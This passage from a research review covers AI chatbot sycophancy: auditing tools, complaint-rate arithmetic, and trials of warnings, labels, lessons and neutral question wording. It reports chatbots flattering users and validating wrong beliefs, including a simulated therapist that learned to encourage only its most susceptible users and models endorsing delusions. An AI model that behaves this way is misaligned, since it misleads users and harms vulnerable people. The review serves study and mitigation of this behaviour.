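Researchers have since tried to make such audits easier to organize. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) examines how companies involve users. It notes that experts may overlook problems that arise, or seem harmful, only in a particular setting. *WeAudit* (2025) offers users a workflow and an online tool for auditing generative AI. Its developers tried both out with users and industry practitioners.

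*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adds AI agents that help a human auditor at each step. One suggests prompts that might produce harmful answers, another points out possible failures, and a third drafts the report. A fourth combines reports from many people for the company's staff to review. Such agents could help with sycophancy by suggesting that the user ask the question from the opposite side, which a user who feels validated is unlikely to try. However, an agent that tends to accept its user's framing could miss the same flattery the user misses.

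### Where a report goes

Dai and colleagues argue that individual reports become useful when someone combines them and acts on the result. They model this on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One report of heart inflammation proves little, but officials can compare the number of reports with the usual rate and investigate when the number is unusually high. For a chatbot, users could submit a conversation and a note, and a surge of reports about dangerous flattery could lead the company to restore an earlier version.

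As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Several other channels exist for different purposes. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, collect events that are usually already in the news. One entry, for example, describes New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Such an entry records misuse by people and wouldn't help anyone discover that a chatbot praises bad plans.

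Companies also run bug bounties, which pay people who find faults, but staff usually handle these reports one at a time. A single flattering answer looks trivial, so staff could easily dismiss a report about it. Anthropic's analysis tool Clio groups large numbers of conversations by subject and can reveal unexpected uses, but it doesn't depend on users noticing anything.

The GPT-4o update is the clearest example so far of a chatbot problem caught through social media. Researchers can also use social media to find slower changes. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of r/ChatGPT that found posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) also used Reddit to collect the risks that users reported for seven chatbots.

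Posts about chatbots spread when they are funny or shocking. Dai and colleagues point out that the April flattery affected nearly everyone and made entertaining screenshots, whereas other serious faults affect few people or are too dull to share.

A formal reporting system would reduce this bias, and a better form can make reporting easier, but users still have to notice a problem before they can report it. This limits the comparison with vaccines. A patient with chest pain knows that something is wrong and may see a doctor who can identify the cause, while a person who has received undeserved praise feels fine and no professional examines them afterward.

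### Why some flattery produces many reports

Even if few people notice flattery and few of those report it, a popular chatbot can generate many reports. The expected number is

people affected × share who notice × share of those who report.

Suppose a chatbot with a billion weekly users flatters all of them a little. Each week 0.2% of them, or two million people, notice, and one in a thousand of those complains, so the company receives 2,000 complaints. Then an update makes the flattery blatant, and the share who notice rises to 1%, or ten million people. At the same complaint rate, the company now receives 10,000 complaints a week. Complaints have risen fivefold, even though 99% of users missed the change and nearly everyone who noticed stayed silent.

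The table adds an invented form of flattery that affects only 100,000 lonely or dependent users, most of whom welcome it.

| Flattery | People affected | Share who notice | Share of those who report | Reports per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and constant | 1,000,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| Suddenly blatant | 1,000,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Aimed at a small group | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |

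The same arithmetic may help explain why OpenAI's trial gave no warning. If a company tried the blatant update on 10,000 people, about 100 would notice, and the expected number of complaints would be 0.1. The trial users could be as perceptive as the public and still make no complaints, while thumbs-up ratings from everyone who enjoyed the flattery would count in the update's favor.

Constant flattery produces many complaints, but they don't stand out because the number is the same every week. The number alone also doesn't show whether the complaints are correct, since two thousand people might have recognized real flattery or mistaken deserved praise for it. A sudden rise after an update is easier to interpret, because the usual mistaken complaints were there before the update too. News coverage can also make people complain more, so the rise isn't proof, but it gives the company a date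 and a recent change to investigate.

Gradual change is hard to notice for a similar reason. If complaints normally vary by 5% from week to week, growth of 2% a week would be hard to see. After a year, complaints would have almost tripled, but only someone who compared them with last year's figure would know. Even that comparison could fail if users got used to flattery and fewer noticed it as it grew.

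Flattery aimed at a small group would produce about one complaint every ten weeks. Even if its targets noticed it as often as the public noticed the blatant update, it would still produce only one complaint a week, among thousands of others. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist, which learned to encourage only its most susceptible users, would be very hard to catch through complaints.

Personalization can cause the same problem in ordinary use, without a model singling out vulnerable people. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about seven percentage points more often on average. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases. If a user reports a sycophantic answer, others may be unable to reproduce it because the same question from another account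 gets a more candid reply.

Sorting reports by the kind of person affected could reveal some of these patterns. Dai and colleagues propose this for loan applicants, in case a bank's algorithm unfairly rejects one group. Rejected applicants know they didn't get the loan, but people who receive personalized flattery may have no complaint to submit. One report every ten weeks is also too few to sort.

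## Trials of warnings, labels and other aids to noticing

Users can only report flattery they notice, so researchers have tried to help them notice more by warning them about flattery, labeling AI-written text, giving lessons, having them decide before reading the chatbot's answer, and changing the wording of questions and instructions.

Warnings, labels and other aids are meant to help people tell sycophantic answers from sound ones, but they may only make people more suspicious of every answer. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 100 answers are sycophantic, and a warning leads someone to reject 10 more answers at random. On average, two of those 10 would be sycophantic and eight would be sound. Few trials include both kinds of answer, which is necessary to test whether an aid improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious.

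### A warning above the chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving chatbot like the one in the *Science* experiments. About a quarter saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The first banner identified the chatbot as AI. The second also warned that the chatbot might agree with and validate people even when they were wrong, and the third added a mention of harm to relationships and well-being.

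The first banner had no detectable effect. The table shows how the other two changed people's ratings compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
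| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and so may give them a false sense of protection. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The warnings weakened people's sense that they were in the right almost as much as their sense that the chatbot was objective, and the true effect on the former could be as large as 0.2. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, so they can't rule out a useful benefit. The evidence that warnings don't affect repairing the conflict is stronger, at least for the longer warning.

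The banners also had only a small effect on trust, so they probably didn't convince many people that the chatbot was flattering them. The trial is better evidence about the effect of banners than about what happens when someone fully recognizes flattery.

People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which would fit the older experiments in which people enjoyed praise they knew was baseless. They also suggest that people may believe a general warning but assume it applies to others.

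Everyone in the trial talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results don't show whether the warned participants would have trusted a candid chatbot less too. They also don't show whether a banner would still have any effect after a month of daily use.

### Labels on what AI has written

Some proposed laws would require chatbots only to identify themselves as AI. This disclosure had no effect in the banner trial, and in the *Science* experiments answers labeled as AI swayed people as much as answers labeled as human.

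Gallegos and colleagues found the same for political messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed people AI-written arguments about four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each argument was labeled as written by AI or by a human expert, or had no label. Hedrih (2026) reports in PsyPost that the messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average, whatever the label. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Ignoring such a label isn't obviously a mistake, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

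A label on each sycophantic answer would be more informative, but no trial seems to have tested one. The closest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues' study of a chatbot that sold e-books. "Sponsored" labels and a warning helped people name the promoted books but didn't significantly change which books they chose. Flattery would be harder to label than advertising. A company knows which books it is paid to promote, but it would need another program to judge which answers are sycophantic, and even experts disagree about that. If the program were reliable, the company could use it to correct the answers instead of labeling them.

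Giving people something to check may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect AI suggestions more, while sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. But this benefit might not extend to sycophancy, because a chatbot can cite real sources and leave out those that contradict the user.

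### A warning that did work

The best result for warnings comes from research on political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The first experiment was about housing policy, and the second covered 15 other topics. Some participants first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

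The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by about half (48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%). The benefit looks smaller on a 100-point scale, where people without a warning moved an average of 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side and the warning reduced that by 2.1 points. The two calculations probably weight the topics differently, so "half" is a rough figure. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

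Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against blanket suspicion. However, Orchinik and Rand had no group that talked to a balanced chatbot, so the warned participants may have resisted good arguments along with bad ones. The researchers measured attitudes right after the conversation and don't report whether the protection lasted.

This chatbot usually argued against what people already believed, so the warning gave them a reason to keep their opinion. To benefit from a warning about flattery, people have to doubt an opinion they like. This difference may well be why the warning worked here and not in the banner trial, though the two also differed in their subjects and measures. It can't explain every result, because warnings also failed with the slanted writing assistants that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested.

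### Lessons

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a trial in which a random group of high school seniors received a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The students then solved math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text didn't significantly reduce this rate, but it led students to ignore more of the correct recommendations.

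Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau got a similar result when they urged people to distrust an AI. Participants sorted geometric shapes with AI advice that the researchers made gradually worse. TRR 318, the research program behind the study, reports that urging skepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students learned how language models work and fail, then practiced judging prompts and answers. Two days later, 116 students, including some who hadn't attended, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

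| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop mainly made students reject bad prompts, and may not have improved their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. On this measure of sensitivity, d′, they scored 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other students, but the difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped students act on doubts more than it helped them detect problems. They assigned whole classes by timetable rather than students at random, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test. They also didn't examine whether students could detect sycophancy.

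In Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment, 60 people ranked items for survival. Between the second and third of four tasks, everyone watched a video that covered sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out, ask for criticism and request evidence.

After people received the second kind of training, the chatbot was much less likely to put their wrong items in the same positions as they had. But it didn't repeat detectably fewer of their wrong items overall, and their final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's. Because both groups watched the first video, the experiment can't show whether knowing about sycophancy helped.

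Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

Another approach is inoculation, which exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation so they can resist stronger manipulation later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961, and *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching AI literacy this way, by letting people experience AI failures instead of only hearing about them. Inoculation has worked fairly well against misinformation, but its benefits can be partial. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) found in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* that inoculation led people to avoid dubious sources but did not neutralize the misinformation itself.

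There is little evidence on inoculation against sycophancy. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, showed that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident about politics. No one seems to have run a trial in which people practice sorting flattering answers from sound ones, learn which they got right, and are tested on new answers a few weeks later. Such feedback helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments discount a chatbot that was always wrong.

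### Deciding first and hearing the other side

People may rely on AI too much because accepting its answer is easier than thinking. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews ways to prevent this, such as delaying the AI's recommendation or asking people to make their own decision first. One experiment cited in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that such designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, can reduce over-reliance on AI in decision-making.

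Deciding first gives people an opinion to compare with the AI's. This is useful when the AI's advice doesn't depend on their opinion, but a sycophantic chatbot that learns their opinion may repeat it, and they may take the match as confirmation. Students in Bo and colleagues' experiment and participants in Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment committed to their own answers first, yet the chatbots still reinforced their mistakes. Neither experiment had a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat. But anyone who uses the technique with a chatbot should write their decision down somewhere other than the prompt.

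A chatbot can also supply the opposing view. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed it more and were more eager to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more detailed messages. The third, an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, had much the same effects as the validating one.

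People can feel they have learned more without judging any better, and the challenging chatbot presumably challenged good ideas as well as bad ones. People also may not choose to be challenged, as Ibrahim and colleagues' earlier experiment with three chatbots showed.

Comparing answers seems to help people notice flattery, as it did in Shi and colleagues' interviews. But no trial seems to have randomly assigned some users to see a second answer and measured whether they got better at recognizing flattery, or whether they still recognized it after the second answer was removed.

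### Changing the question or the instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested that users word questions neutrally, start a fresh conversation, check answers against other sources, or use custom instructions to tell the chatbot how to behave.

Neutral wording has the best support. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each question as a statement in ten ways. For example, "Is my sister being unreasonable?" could become "I am convinced that my sister is being unreasonable." Two language models scored the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

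Statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy than questions, which produced almost none. Answers became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain, and "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes". The researchers wrote the prompts as single messages on matters without a clear right answer, so the gap could be different in a long conversation.

A user can seek confirmation even when asking a question. Germani and Spitale give the example "Climate change is exaggerated, right?" They want AI literacy lessons to teach people to avoid such prompts, but they think many users don't realize that their wording already contains the answer they want.

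The case for fresh conversations is less direct and rests partly on Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier endorsements of a delusion predicted later ones. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment* (2026) reports that personalizing a model increases its emotional alignment with the user. A new conversation won't help with this personalization effect if the chatbot remembers earlier ones, so the user would also have to turn its memory off.

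Cross-checking needs an independent source. Asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor check because the question can make models abandon correct answers, according to evidence cited in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

Instructing models to avoid sycophancy has had mixed results. Lee cites a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced answers that endorsed delusions by 73.8%. But in *SWAY* (2026), the effect of telling models "Do not be sycophantic" varied widely, and sometimes sycophancy increased. A longer instruction, to consider what the answer would be if the user's assumption were true and if it were false, reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in most models. The models still answered both yes and no in reasonable proportions, so they hadn't simply switched to contradicting everyone.

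AISI also found that telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy much more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Having a separate model rewrite the statement worked best.

These tests measured the chatbots' answers, not whether people noticed anything. Neutral wording and better instructions could protect users who never learn to recognize flattery, and a custom instruction could keep working after the user has forgotten about it. But users who judge an instruction by whether the chatbot sounds less flattering may be misled, because the chatbot could drop the compliments and still take their side.

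### Who should do the work

Most of these aids require effort from the people least likely to see the need for it. Someone who feels that a chatbot has understood them has little reason to rephrase the question or ask for the other side. A company can make such changes for everyone at once, for example by adding AISI's rewriting step to its chatbot's standing instructions. Developers have already made some progress. AISI found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

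Germani and Spitale therefore place responsibility with developers and institutions. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues call for new regulation, which could include testing models for sycophancy before release. Ibrahim and colleagues want chatbots to offer several perspectives, or to ask questions that help people think through a situation before validating their view. A company could also use a warning banner as an excuse for doing none of this, by pointing to it when someone gets hurt.

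One argument for helping users directly, even if developers are to blame, is that people are using sycophantic chatbots now, and companies have mixed motives for changing them because many users enjoy the flattery. Some people will also keep using older models, or models from companies that ignore the problem. Germani and Spitale accept part of this argument, since they blame developers for the behavior but still recommend teaching users to write better prompts. Orchinik and Rand also found that a few sentences can sometimes protect people.

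Warning banners about flattery have at best a small effect on people's judgments, and telling people to distrust chatbots in general can make them reject good advice. Teaching people to ask open questions has more support, because it improves the answers even when users can't tell a flattering answer from a sound one. This approach still needs a trial with real users, who may not remember to use it when they are upset and want someone to agree with them.
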